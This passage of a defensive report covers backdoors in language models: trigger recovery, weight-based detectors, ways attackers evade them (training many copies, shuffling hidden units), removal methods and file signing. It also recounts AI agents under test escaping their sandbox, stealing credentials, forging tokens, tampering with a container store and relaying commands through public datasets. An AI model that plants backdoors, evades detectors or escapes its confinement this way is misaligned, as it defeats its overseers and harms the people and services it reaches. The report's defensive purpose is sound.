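This worked on three simple backdoors in models based on Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer anything related to fruit, and the strongest features were berries, nuts and similar foods. Another reacted only when a prompt combined fruit with snow sports, and the method found both topics. For the third, Hua designed the backdoor and Qin knew only the fixed reply, which complained about pseudoscience. The method gave Qin a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with several irrelevant ones. He tried prompts with different combinations and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

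The fixed replies gave hints, since a complaint about pseudoscience suggests a topic, but the fruit trigger could be recovered from the words "I won't answer" alone. The method failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from its warnings about bananas. They found changes that produced the warning, but none had a readable connection to peanuts. They have since stopped working on the method, though they think others could improve it.

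### Training a model to name its trigger

A simpler idea is to ask the model what its trigger is. This usually fails because a model that learns "the trigger leads to this behaviour" doesn't automatically learn the reverse, "this behaviour comes from the trigger". Some of the BAIT researchers tried to overcome this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good guesses. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, first fine-tune the backdoored model on its original training data with questions and answers swapped. They then ask it to propose a trigger, attach the proposal to ten test prompts, and measure the share on which the payload appears. The reward is

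R = (s + s × l) / 2

where s is that share and l is a score between 0 and 1 that favours short proposals. A short guess that doesn't work earns nothing. The system also stores promising guesses and reuses them, because correct ones are rare at first.

The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 by how closely the best of its five guesses matched the true trigger. Scores for five backdoors were at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1 afterwards. The 0.54 was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model guessed five repetitions, which also activated the backdoor. One model's guesses went from useless to nearly right within about 20 training steps.

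A team reusing a public model probably couldn't get the data needed for the preparation. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers left out the swapped training data, which has to include the poisoned examples, and a publisher is unlikely to share those. The team would also need to know the payload to score the guesses. The method is better suited to a company that has fine-tuned a model on outside contributions, kept the data, and noticed something wrong with the result.

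### Backdoors the researchers planted themselves

Almost all of this evidence comes from backdoors that the researchers or their colleagues planted to test detectors, because no malicious backdoor has been confirmed in a public model's weights. The results may depend heavily on choices the researchers made. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied how they planted backdoors to see whether detectors with high benchmark scores would still work. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary, detection was very sensitive to how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor.

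Most of the tests also use attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. In the BAIT experiments, however, the researchers trained some models on normal replies containing scattered pieces of the payload, to weaken the link between its words. When poisoned examples and these altered replies each made up 20% of the data, the score fell to 0.89, just below BAIT's threshold, while the attack success rate was 91%. But the false trigger rate was 9% and accuracy on normal tasks fell by a third, so ordinary testing would have a good chance of exposing the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could similarly train a model to ignore partial triggers, but they did not test their scanner against such a model.

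An attacker may be able to evade the scanner without a special technique, by training several copies of a backdoored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each type of model with several random seeds, and for some types the scanner caught two copies and missed the third. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoored models and each copy's result is independent, an attacker who trains ten copies has a 72% chance of getting at least one past it. Independence is doubtful here too, because the scanner caught all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini. But an attacker who has the scanner can test each copy before uploading anything.

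## Detecting a backdoor by reading the weights, and the limits of any detector

A model file contains the weights that produce a backdoor's payload whether or not a test includes the trigger, so a team might find signs of the payload in the weights without guessing the trigger or running an untrusted model. Because a model can have billions of weights, every method needs a way to narrow the search.

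### What fine-tuning changed

A team that has both a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

For an adapter, the difference is BA, the product of its two thin matrices. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then splits the difference into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part works like a rule that adds u to the layer's output when the pattern given by the vector v is present in its input. The singular value σ is the strength of the addition, and the strongest part comes first. An adapter of width 16 has at most 16 parts per matrix, while a full fine-tune can have thousands.

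A backdoor that gives one response to one phrase is a simple rule, so it may appear as a single strong part. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches many things at once and should spread its strength more evenly. Two hypothetical updates with three parts each show how to measure this:

| Update | Singular values | Share of the largest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 8, 1, 1 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Even | 4, 3, 3 | 40% | 1.09 |

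The entropy is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is each value's share of the total. It is low when one part dominates.

A team can also check which tokens u affects most. A language model stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of u with a token's output vector measures how strongly the change affects that token. If the tokens with the largest dot products for a strong direction are all forms of one odd word, that word may belong to a payload.

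### Detectors for adapters

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from such measurements. It calculates five statistics for each of the four matrices in an attention layer (query, key, value and output). These are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the share of the largest singular value, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. A simple classifier turns the 20 numbers into a score. The researchers trained one classifier for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and each classifier made no mistakes when tested on 50 new adapters of each kind.

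However, the test adapters closely resembled the training adapters. Both sets used the same two triggers, a rare token and a short phrase, and the same poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. Every adapter changed a single layer, whereas published adapters usually change many. The researchers also picked a layer where detection was easy. On their combined scale from 0 to 1, the separation between clean and poisoned adapters was 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9.

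The clean adapters had learned ordinary tasks such as answering questions. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, notes that detectors of this kind have not been tested on clean models that follow a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A harmless adapter that ends every reply with a company's name might look just as concentrated as a malicious one. Even with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, the false positive rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

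A team would also need labelled clean and poisoned adapters for each new model family, because the most useful statistic differs between families. Kurtosis alone almost separated the two groups for Llama but did much worse for Gemma. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the method, but acknowledge that one could try to spread the change over more directions.

*Z-PEFT* (2026) describes a newer detector that keeps separate information about each attention head, because summaries of a whole matrix can lose local signs of a backdoor. It distinguished backdoored adapters from clean ones almost perfectly for familiar kinds of attack, and reportedly did well on unfamiliar ones.

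CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (16 November 2026) proposes a two-stage method. According to Bulut, the first stage takes each direction that the fine-tuning writes, translates it into tokens, and flags suspicious models. The second stage runs only the flagged models and uses their next-token probabilities to search for a trigger. This order makes sense for a hub because the first stage takes little compute and the second can clear some of the first stage's false alarms.

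### A language model reads a one-page summary

These classifiers output a score that doesn't show whether somebody asked for the change. For example, a company may pay a supplier to move its code to a new web address, in which case the fine-tuned model is meant to replace the old one. Bulut tested whether a language model could distinguish requested changes from unrequested ones when given the purpose of the fine-tuning.

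In an earlier trial, Bulut gave a leading language model the weights of small fine-tuned models and a place to run its own analysis code. Given 17 pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean model, it picked the backdoored one every time. When it had to judge one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. In many cases it spotted the change in the output but did not report a backdoor unless it could also identify the trigger. The single-model result matters more, because a team reusing a public model rarely has a clean version to compare it with.

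For the main experiment, Bulut wrote a script that condenses the weight change into one page of 80 rows. Half of the rows list the tokens most closely aligned with the strongest directions of the change. The other half cover tokens from six example tasks and list the words that the change in the last layer makes more likely at each token. The script runs no text through either model, and it compares each row with clean fine-tunes that the team has to make itself.

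GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the example tasks and a brief describing what the fine-tuning should change. It estimated the probability that the fine-tuned model did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover, and Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. The main backdoor sent requests to a different address when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The correct addresses ended in "test" and the attacker's in "invalid", both reserved endings under which nobody can register an address. A row on one backdoored model's page showed that fine-tuning had raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This had not happened in any of 22 clean fine-tunes.

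GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 models that had learned this backdoor, and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. Bulut puts the underlying false positive rate at no more than 4.07%, with 95% confidence. The 320 clean models give much firmer evidence about false positives than the 13 used to test Microsoft's scanner.

GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the evidence. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, but 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the new address. Detection fell from 15 of 16 models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the data to 11 of 16 when they made up 4%. Bulut didn't test lower rates.

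#### Simpler methods did about as well

Bulut compared the language model with a short script that reads the same page and looks for a new word in a web address. The language model was right 92.8% of the time and the script 88.8%, averaged over several kinds of test. This difference could be due to chance.

In a second comparison, Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on the six example tasks with their answers, without any trigger, and listed the words that the fine-tuned model made at least twice as likely. This took only twelve runs. GPT-6 Astra then read that list instead of the page about the weights.

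| Models | Weights, read by GPT-6 Astra | Weights, read by the script | Outputs, read by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 26 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | – | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | – | 1 of 48 |

The output comparison worked because a backdoored model gave the attacker's word slightly more probability even without the trigger. The comparison's lead on full fine-tunes is not statistically significant, but its lead on adapters is too large to be chance. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the half of Bulut's page that covers another part of the last layer was empty. This weakness is specific to Bulut's page, since the detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built reads those attention matrices.

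The page was much less useful for other backdoors:

| Hidden rule | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Sends requests to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Sends requests to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Adds an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

An attacker might well prefer the one-character change because a programmer reading the code could easily miss it. The method seems to find rules that replace a whole word at a place the page happens to examine.

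In a small trial on a model with one billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones. A second commercial model did about as well on the pages from the small model, but an open model that Bulut ran locally flagged nothing. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knows it. Such an attacker controls the weights from which the script makes the page, and might be able to use them to influence the language model that reads the page.

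### What a flag means on a large hub

Suppose somebody ran Bulut's method on 100,000 fine-tuned models, and one in 1,000 had a backdoor of the main kind. The one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real share. The expected results are:

true alarms: 100 × 40/47 = 85

false alarms: 99,900 × 7/320 = 2,185

share of alarms that are right: 85 / (85 + 2,185) = 3.7%

More than 96% of the flagged models would be clean. For half of the flagged models to be backdoored, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.085%, or about one clean model in 1,200. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is this low would require testing it on about 3,500 clean models without a single false alarm.

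The scan would still cut the number of models that need a closer look from 100,000 to 2,270. Suppose a second test kept 90% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones. About 77 true alarms and 44 false ones would remain, so nearly two-thirds would be correct. The second test adds little, however, if it wrongly flags the same unusual but clean models as the first.

A team checking one model can use the same rates. If the model has a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor before the check, a flag raises that chance to 3.7% and a pass lowers it to about 0.015%. But if the backdoor is like the two that another language model proposed, which had a detection rate of 2 in 16, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.09%.

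### Backdoors that hide from one comparison or the other

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built backdoors designed to hide from an output comparison, which Bulut's were not. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model mention whales and one that made it comply with harmful requests. They compared each model with its base, an approach called model diffing, by its weights, by its internal activations on ordinary text, and by its output probabilities. They scored each method by how high a word that named the backdoor, such as "whale", appeared in the ranked lists of tokens it produced.

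On the original backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as any other method. The researchers then trained new versions with a penalty for departing from the base model when the trigger was absent. This pushed the words that revealed the backdoor far down the lists produced by comparing activations and outputs, but barely affected the best weight comparison. Across 12 settings, six with the penalty, that comparison ranked a revealing word among its top ten tokens in 11. Unlike a direct translation into tokens, it corrected for how later layers transform an earlier layer's output.

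An attacker can fool the weight comparison too, by shuffling the hidden units inside a layer. Their order doesn't affect what the layer computes, so the model behaves exactly as before, but subtraction now compares mismatched units, and the large differences that result hide the backdoor. Differences that large might themselves make a team suspicious. The attacker can also train only the matrices that read a layer's input, because the method examines those that write its output. Neither trick hid the backdoor from the other two comparisons, so a team with both models should compare weights and behaviour, though an attacker might combine the tricks.

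The researchers had to choose in advance which word would reveal the backdoor, so the ranking is not a detector. A real auditor would have to read the lists and decide which words look wrong.

The matrices that read a layer's input can also help identify the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly the changed matrices responded to each token, and the trigger came first or second when the payload did not dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same trigger with normal answers. The method shows which tokens a model has learned to detect, so a team still has to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

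### Models with a few edited neurons

Fine-tuning changes weights broadly, but an attacker can also edit a few neurons by hand. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could recognise such edits. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 up to two hours with each of 217 models, 114 with edited neurons and 103 unedited public models. According to Bulut, the agents could inspect the weights and run the model.

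| Auditor | Models | Called tampered | Called clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Each auditor raised only one or two false alarms. GPT-6 Astra never cleared a model, so a team that used only cleared models would have to reject all 217. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the unedited models, but it also cleared 47 of the backdoored ones.

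The researchers also built an automatic detector, based partly on clues the agents had found. It examines every neuron in the last feed-forward layer and looks for one whose weights are unusually large or small, or are aligned in the way this attack requires. It needs no base model for comparison. In a test on 66 models, it caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%).

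All the edited models came from the same attack on three base models, and the detector had trained on other examples of that attack. An attacker who edits a different layer or spreads the payload over more neurons may not leave the same pattern. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that simple weight statistics can miss both broad edits and edits to a single neuron.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

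The largest organised effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, dated January 2026, compares two main approaches.

Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect statistically. This is a reason for caution about Bulut's results, most of which come from a model hundreds of times smaller than those many teams use. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to a likely trigger, needed more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions,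 especially as the models got larger.

Detectors for image classifiers also often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each type of AI. The final report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Microsoft's scanner and the methods above are newer than the report, but so far they have worked only for particular payloads or ways of planting a backdoor.

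The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. If most photographs of cows in a dataset show them on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this like a deliberate trigger. Natural trojans make a detector's false positive rate harder to interpret, because a detector that reports an attack on an untampered model may have found a real weakness.

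### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard assumptions in cryptography. Undetectable here means that for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ ε

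where ε is so small that it makes no practical difference. The test may flag every model or none, but it can't tell backdoored models from honest ones.

They proved this for two kinds of tester. A black-box tester can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker can hide a backdoor in any model from this tester by using a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key creates signatures and a public key checks them. The altered model checks whether one part of an input contains a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if so. To find a trigger, the tester would have to forge a signature, and the security of digital signatures rests on the assumption that nobody can do this in a reasonable time. But someone who reads the weights may notice the part that checks signatures.

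A white-box tester sees everything: the architecture, the weights and the training data. For this tester the proof covers only certain simple learning methods, which calculate a set of random features and train nothing but the final step. A typical classifier of this type takes its answer from the sign of

a₁ cos(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ cos(w₂·x + b₂) + …

An honest developer draws the vectors wᵢ at random and trains only the numbers aᵢ. The attacker chooses a secret vector s and draws each wᵢ so that wᵢ·s is close to an odd multiple of π. Adding s to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, and so reverses the answer. Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones without knowing s would mean solving a problem closely related to "learning with errors", which cryptographers believe is hard and use as a basis for encryption.

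The attacker uses clean data and the prescribed training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. Inspecting the dataset and the training code would therefore reveal nothing wrong. But this white-box proof does not apply to language models, because their developers train all the layers. The proof rules out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors, though some backdoors can still be detected, as the detectors above show.

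According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 how an attacker can write a cryptographic check directly into a model's weights. In 2025, Christiano and colleagues described backdoors that no defence can stop if the attacker chooses the model's function directly.

Kaneko proved a limit on attackers who only poison data. If an attacker can install a trigger rule by training a model on examples labelled according to that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for a defender to learn in this way, training can't install it either. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko used rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together with an easy rule and stayed at chance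 with a hard one.

Kaneko's result offers limited reassurance to a team reusing a model, because it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from known examples, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. A team that has just downloaded a model has no triggered examples. It might get some after an incident, and could then learn to recognise other inputs that follow the same rule.

The undetectability proofs also do not rule out removing a backdoor without ever finding out whether the model had one.

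## Removing, verifying and containing what cannot be cleared

Suppose the payroll team has run every check it has the resources for on a downloaded model and found nothing definite. The model may still have a backdoor, because detectors miss many kinds. If a model from a more trusted publisher would do the job, switching usually takes less work than repairing this one. If the team keeps this model, it can retrain it in a way that tends to destroy backdoors, make sure that nobody alters the files, and limit the damage the model could do.

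### Further training on clean data

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean examples in the hope of removing the backdoor. This often fails, as it did with the sleeper agents, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues tried to remove backdoors that made Llama-3.1-8B models answer harmful requests. They fine-tuned the models on harmful requests paired with refusals. This lowered the attack success rate from 77.8% to 24.2% when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, but only from 83.8% to 57.6% when it was a random string and from 92.9% to 87.9% when it was Shakespearean style. Deleting the smallest half of the adapter's weights, or storing the model in 4 bits, left every rate above 68%.

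### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A more promising repair is to plant a second backdoor and then train it away. The team chooses a trigger and fine-tunes the model to respond to it with a payload, then fine-tunes the model again on inputs that pair the same trigger with normal replies. If both backdoors rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, removing the known one should damage the unknown one too.

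Iwahana and colleagues looked for this shared machinery by measuring how a trigger t changes the model's internal state h:

Δ(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the middle and later layers, pairs of the same kind scored 0.8 to 1.0, and pairs of different kinds scored 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise because all the backdoors led to similar replies.

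The researchers then planted and removed their own backdoor, using 200 triggered examples for each stage. The table gives the range across the three kinds of unknown trigger. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, a test in which another model rates replies from 0 to 10.

| Model | Attack success rate before | After | Conversation score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8–92.9% | 1.0–7.1% | 5.04–5.30 | 5.19–5.44 |
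| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7–87.9% | 1.0–3.0% | 5.05–5.22 | 5.09–5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5–86.9% | 0–1.0% | 4.58–4.63 | 4.04–4.16 |

These rates are far lower than those that remained after ordinary fine-tuning, and only Mistral clearly got worse at conversation. Each rate comes from 99 prompts, so 1.0% is a single prompt, and the true rate could be as high as 3% even when the measured rate is zero.

The method's main weakness is that the team has to know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. The planted backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, as the unknown one did. When the researchers instead planted one that made the model insult users, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different payloads, which would take more computing and might make the model less capable. They did not test the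 method against a backdoor designed to resist it.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a version that requires no guess about the payload. They teach the model extra harmless material, in this case science questions, and then make it unlearn that material while it continues to train on ordinary questions. If h₀ is the model's original internal representation of the extra material and h the current one, the unlearning stage minimises

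1 − cos(h, −h₀)

This value is 2 at the start and reaches 0 when the representation points in the opposite direction.

Across three models, the attack success rate fell from 93–99% to about 1%, while perplexity on simple stories (higher is worse) rose by 11–25%. A more common unlearning method, which trains the model to get the extra material wrong, cut the attack success rate to 1–2% but raised perplexity by 67–95%.

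These results probably overstate how well the method works. The triggers were simple text patterns such as typos and repeated words. The researchers also used the same set of ordinary questions to train the backdoored model and to clean it, but a team reusing a public model seldom has the publisher's data. The sizes they report for two of the three models differ between their text and their results.

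### Removing backdoors from agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied what happens to the original backdoor at each stage. They used agents built on Qwen3-8B. The triggers included cities, a range of network addresses, languages and a formal tone, and the payloads were actions such as deleting a folder of access keys or transferring money. In 115 experiments, they planted an original backdoor, A, and then a known one, B, with the following results for A:

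| What happened to A after planting B | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56% |
| A's trigger now set off B's action | 19% |
| Partly survived | 10% |
| Still worked | 15% |

The researchers then trained B away in 40 runs, and A's success rate was below 5% in 35 of them. These were 21 of the 22 runs that taught the model to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task, and 14 of the 18 that taught it to announce the trigger and decline the malicious action. The first method lowered ordinary performance by about four percentage points. Planting B had probably already erased A in some of these runs.

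A real team could measure only B. B's success rate fell to zero in 37 of these 40 runs and to 1–2% in the other three, so B looked harmless in all of them, but A's rate was still 5% or more in five. Even a rate below 5% can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 4%, 50 tries give an 87% chance of at least one success.

In Huang's experiments, removing B usually removed A, although the two often had different payloads. Iwahana's method failed when the payloads differed. The difference may be because all of Huang's backdoors made the model write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before making a tool call. When A and B had the same kind of trigger, they also shared this phrase, and A never survived intact. A real attacker would have good reason to leave the phrase out, so Huang's method may work less well on real backdoors.

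It also worked less well on models with two to four backdoors. Planting B erased only 36% of them, though removing B afterwards brought the success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Even when the researchers assumed the defender had found one of the attacker's own triggers, training it away cleared only 52 of 60 other backdoors. A team that finds one trigger therefore shouldn't assume that removing it fixes the model.

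A team that tries this should give B a harmless payload, since the attacker's trigger may set it off. It should also measure the model's ordinary ability afterwards, because with badly chosen training settings, six of Huang's adapters learned their backdoor perfectly but completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks. The repaired models also kept traces of the original trigger in their middle layers, so later fine-tuning might conceivably revive the backdoor.

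### Removal with a proof

None of these repairs is guaranteed to work, but *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some simple cases a defender can remove any backdoor, including one that no test can detect. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a scattered 15% of inputs. A user who wants 27 + 45 picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for three other sums:

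27 + 60 = 87

45 − 60 = 85 (modulo 100)

87 + 85 = 72 (modulo 100)

The answer is correct. Because the user never asked for 27 + 45, an attacker who had corrupted only that sum would gain nothing. All three calls are right with probability 0.85³ ≈ 61%. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and the errors are independent, the most common answer is right about 99% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models. Suppose a tax office buys a model that picks out suspicious returns, and the seller has secretly made it approve everyone on a list. To assess one person's return, the office runs the model on random, ordinary-looking returns instead and calculates the person's result from the outputs. An accurate model must be right about most ordinary returns, so the secret list has little influence. Using slightly altered versions of the person's own return would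 not work, because the seller could have corrupted the model's outputs for all of those too.

The calculation works only if the true answers follow a suitable pattern. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, and answers that follow certain yes-or-no rules, such as small decision trees. They don't help with language models, because nobody knows how to work out a good reply to an employee's email from a model's replies to random emails. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

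### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

A repair or a careful test is useful only if the team keeps using the same files, which it can check with a cryptographic hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash using SHA-256, a common hash function. It is practical with the older MD5, so a hostile publisher could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one that share an MD5 hash.

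Pinning means always loading one exact version. The team stores the version's identifier and the hash of every file, and its software refuses anything that doesn't match. This prevents switches like Mir2k's, but it also blocks the publisher's corrections, so somebody has to review updates and decide when to adopt them.

A hash doesn't show who made a file. For that, the publisher can add a digital signature. The publisher lists the hashes of all the files in a manifest M and signs the list with a private key k:

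s = Sign(k, M)

Anyone with the public key can check that the signature s was made over the manifest M with the matching private key. The manifest has to include the small files as well as the weights, or an attacker could change the chat template without invalidating the signature.

Suppose a company called Alder signs a model, and the payroll team already has Alder's real public key. The table shows what the check would reveal in several situations.

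| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| A mirror site changed the weights | Fails |
| Someone replaced the chat template after Alder signed | Fails |
| An Alder employee planted a backdoor before the company signed | Passes |
| Alder unknowingly trained on a poisoned dataset | Passes |
| A thief signed an altered model with Alder's stolen key | Passes |
| A volunteer made a quantized copy | Alder's signature doesn't cover the copy |

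A valid signature therefore shows that someone with Alder's key approved these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. It is not evidence that Alder was honest or that its training data was clean.

A bill of materials provides some of the information that a signature leaves out. It is a machine-readable list of the base model, datasets, adapters and tools that went into a product, with their versions and hashes. It is most useful after someone finds a problem in one of those components. When the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported abuse images in NudeNet, a team with such a list could have searched it for that dataset and for models trained on it. But the publisher writes the list and can leave things out, through dishonesty or carelessness.

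### The break-in at Hugging Face

An intrusion in July 2026 showed why teams should keep their own records. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models, working as agents, escaped and searched Hugging Face for solutions to their test tasks. They found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that these accounts could change files on the site. They then used malicious datasets to run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also stole signing material, forged an access token with it, and used the token to download a private file.

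On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). The company had also verified its published software packages and container images (ready-made software environments). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the company's more detailed account of 27 July, which found that the agents had gained write access to its systems but that no unauthorised code, image or package had shipped. According to OpenAI, the agents did change a private source-code repository, but nobody merged the change into the product. They also used public dataset repositories to store stolen data and pass commands to one another.

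The intruders could therefore alter at least some files, but the available evidence suggests they didn't corrupt models or datasets that others use. A team that had recorded its own hashes before July could check the files it depends on without waiting for the investigation. A match with a hash on the hub's own page is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can change the file may also be able to change the page. For the same reason, a publisher should keep its signing key off the hub.

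In a related attack inside OpenAI's network, an agent tampered with a store of software so that anyone who requested a trusted container image by name could have received the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. Software that checked the image against a recorded hash, instead of relying on its name, would have rejected the agent's version.

### Limiting what the model can do

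Before trusting a new model, a team should load its files on a separate virtual machine that has no passwords, customer data or network connection. Any hostile code in them would then have little to steal and no way to send it out. Datasets need the same precaution, because the intruders at Hugging Face got in through the software that reads datasets.

Once the model is in use, its permissions limit the damage it can do. A payroll assistant that can read only the record of the employee using it can leak one salary per conversation, while one that can read the whole database can leak every salary at once. Actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, should need a person's approval.

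The team should also block every outside address the product doesn't need. This would have stopped SilentCall's uploads unless the attacker's storage service was on the permitted list. The team should remove Hugging Face from that list once the download is finished, because both the ARTEX agent's malicious models and OpenAI's escaped agents used it to carry stolen data.

OpenAI's test environment blocked direct internet access but let the agents use a shared service for software packages, and they escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. Any permitted connection can therefore be a way out. OpenAI later moved the tests into small virtual machines, removed the package service and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Most backdoors would be easier to contain than these agents, because a payload like SilentCall's repeats one fixed command and doesn't search for another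 way out.

Alerts help only if somebody acts on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the tests, but the people on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. The agents reached Hugging Face's systems two weeks later. A small team can avoid this by deciding in advance which events shut the model off automatically.

Monitoring should check the model's tool calls and not rely on its replies, which left out the uploads in SilentCall's case. Simple rules also help, such as refusing any request that sends data to a new address.

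None of this stops a payload that stays within the model's permissions. A payroll assistant can give a wrong tax figure without using any tool, and a coding assistant can write a security flaw into a file it is supposed to edit. Only someone who checks the answer or the code will catch these problems.

### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in March 2025. The taxonomy distinguishes poisoned data from tampered models, covers attacks through suppliers and gives teams a common vocabulary, but it imposes no duties. Two months later, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued voluntary guidance on AI data security. The agencies recommend using reliable sources, recording the data's provenance, using hashes to detect changes and digitally signing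 approved versions.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but its main duties on data apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An assistant that only answers payroll questions would probably not count as high-risk. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a team that may be affected should check the current dates.

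### A procedure for a small team

The steps below start with checks that take little effort and give clear results. A team whose model can spend money or delete files should plan step 8 first, because it works even if every check misses the fault.

| Step | Fault it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the original publisher's repository and check the full account name | Imitations and reused names | A hostile or careless publisher |
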